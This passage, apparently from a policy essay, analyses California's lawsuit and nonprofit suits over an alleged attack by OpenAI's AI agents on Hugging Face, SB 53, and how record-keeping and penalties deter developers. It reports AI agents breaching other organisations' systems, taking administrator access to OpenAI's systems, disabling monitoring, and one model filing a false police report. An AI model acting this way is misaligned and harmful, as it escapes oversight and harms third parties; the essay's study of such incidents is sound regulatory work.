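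California also alleges that OpenAI resisted its subpoenas. According to the state, the company handed over some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, with only general descriptions of selected incidents. An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had cooperated constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. He also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack. OpenAI might have met officials readily while withholding documents they wanted, so the judge may have to compare what the subpoenas demanded with what the company produced.

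SB 53 isn't among the laws cited on the complaint's first page. The complaint could still rely on it, because a plaintiff can use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce duties in other statutes. But the older nuisance and unfair-competition laws have practical advantages for the state. They allow a judge to order changes, whereas SB 53's penalty section provides for fines. The Unfair Competition Law's maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation is much lower than SB 53's, but courts can count a separate violation for each person a company misled, so the maximum for 100,000 misled customers would be $250 million.

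SB 53 may also not have covered the attack. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules. This is easier to understand for the disclosure rules, since most of the incidents that must be reported under SB 53 involve death or injury. Enforcement is less clear, because the law also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, whether or not anyone was hurt. If OpenAI's statutory framework had promised a secure sandbox or constant monitoring, the attorney general could have tried to enforce that promise.

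### Two suits by nonprofits

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private organisations have tried to hold developers responsible under other laws. On 29 September, seven weeks before the state's suit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The group argues that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

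According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the nonprofit LASST alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer crime law, which forbids knowingly entering other people's computer systems, or causing someone to enter them, without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". A California law in force since January 2026 limits OpenAI's ability to argue that its AI agents acted on their own, because a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. LASST may still have trouble proving that OpenAI acted "knowingly" if the company learned of the attack only afterwards.

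A second suit, filed on 12 November, seeks a much broader remedy. The advocacy group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to stop them from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). They argue that the companies have violated the Unfair Competition Law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including computers.

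According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits call several practices unlawful in themselves, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and developing superintelligence. As of 13 November, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.

The nonprofits must first show that they are entitled to sue, which under the Unfair Competition Law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. The four nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers from AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. If the nonprofits can sue, they must still persuade a judge to stop work at five of the world's largest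 AI developers, which no legislature has done.

Lawsuits usually come after harm, but this one is mainly an attempt to prevent it by having the court impose a rule under existing law. The judge would have to decide how dangerous future models might be and whether a freeze in California would make the world safer if developers elsewhere continued. The state's case is narrower and easier to judge, because it concerns one company's past conduct and the court could order specific changes, such as better monitoring.

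Both California and the nonprofits use the developers' own statements as evidence. The nonprofits quote company leaders who have warned of catastrophe, and California cites OpenAI's reports about AI agents that disabled its monitoring. This makes it harder for the companies to argue that nobody could have expected an accident. It may also make them more cautious about publishing warnings, although a company selling shares must still disclose serious risks to investors.

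### New rules after the attack

In August, a month after announcing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. Constantin reports that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to the law. OpenAI wanted SB 53 to cover models during training and evaluation, when the attack took place, and to require developers to monitor those models for potentially serious incidents. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to keep models from getting around a company's internal security.

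OpenAI proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident: model behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face, but not some of the other incidents in the lawsuits.

| Alleged incident | Would OpenAI's definition cover it? |
|---|---|
| AI agents gained access to an Australian government health database without permission | Probably, if the data were confidential |
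| AI agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems | No, because OpenAI isn't another organisation |
| An Anthropic model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police | No, unless it got past the police's security to do so |

An attack on a developer's own systems may be one of the most important incidents to report, because those systems can include the tools that monitor its AI agents. OpenAI's separate request for stronger internal security would help prevent such attacks but would not require developers to report them. A legislator could start from OpenAI's reporting proposal and delete the requirement that the victim be someone other than the developer.

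OpenAI has reasons to support new rules besides preventing another attack. A law would make its competitors pay for the same monitoring, and a company under investigation may want to look cooperative. A rule that OpenAI helped write might also be milder than one legislators wrote without it. These motives are a reason to check the proposal's definitions against past incidents, though they don't make it a bad proposal.

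The attack also helped put new controls on the political agenda. Governor Newsom's working group and Anthropic's proposal for court-ordered pauses both came in the months after it. McCubbins and Schwartz expected an alarm to lead legislators to correct a particular failure, as Congress did with the veterans' hospitals. This case also exposed a gap in the law, which hadn't required OpenAI to raise the alarm.

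### Whether punishment can replace fixed procedures

Bawn argued that legislators can partly replace statutory limits with oversight after the fact. Whether they can do so for AI developers depends on what the statute requires.

Rules about safeguards and punishment for harm can each partly replace the other. If a law required developers to disconnect their test computers from the internet and they complied, fewer AI agents could attack anyone, so there would be less harm for the threat of a lawsuit to prevent. Conversely, a developer that was certain to pay for every break-in might disconnect the computers even if no law required it.

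Rules about records usually make punishment more effective instead. In the earlier example, a developer would lose $42 million if someone discovered its early release. Suppose the chance of discovery is 0.3 without reliable logs and 0.6 with them. The logs then raise the expected loss from $12.6 million to $25.2 million, which is more than the $20 million the developer would gain, so they are enough to deter the early release. If discovery would cost it only $10 million, the same logs would add just $3 million to the expected loss, and it would still release early. Good records and large penalties therefore make each other more effective.

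The Hugging Face case shows that punishment doesn't always depend on records that the law requires. California was able to sue without an incident report under SB 53 because Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI announced it. The state could also use OpenAI's publications and its answers to investigators. But Hugging Face is a technology company that could detect an intrusion. A small business or a hospital might not notice one, and if a model caused trouble only inside the developer, no outsider would be able to complain.

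The dispute over the subpoenas shows the limits of investigating without a record-keeping requirement. A subpoena can obtain existing documents, but it can't make a company go back and record what its AI agents did in May. Even when the documents exist, investigators have to know what to ask for. If the law had required OpenAI to keep a log of every loss of control during testing, the attorney general could have asked for that log by name. Failing to keep it would have been a violation even if he couldn't prove that any particular test was unsafe.

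The penalty for missing records has to be large enough to make keeping them worthwhile. A developer that would lose $42 million if its log became public, but would be fined only $1 million for not keeping one, has a financial reason not to keep one. Legislators could raise the fine or tell courts to presume that a missing log would have supported the state's case. Courts sometimes draw a similar conclusion when a party destroys evidence.

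Legislators can also make it easier to punish developers by changing the rules for lawsuits in advance, as California did when it barred defendants from blaming an autonomous AI system. The rule doesn't specify how developers must test their models, but they know before testing that this defense won't work in court.

Fixed procedures could weaken later punishment if courts let a developer avoid all liability by showing that it had followed its framework. Shavell thought that obeying a safety rule shouldn't automatically free a company from liability, because otherwise a company with unusually high risks would have no reason to do more than the rule required. His argument is stronger when the company wrote the rule. If following a framework were enough to defeat a lawsuit, a developer could reduce its liability by promising very little.
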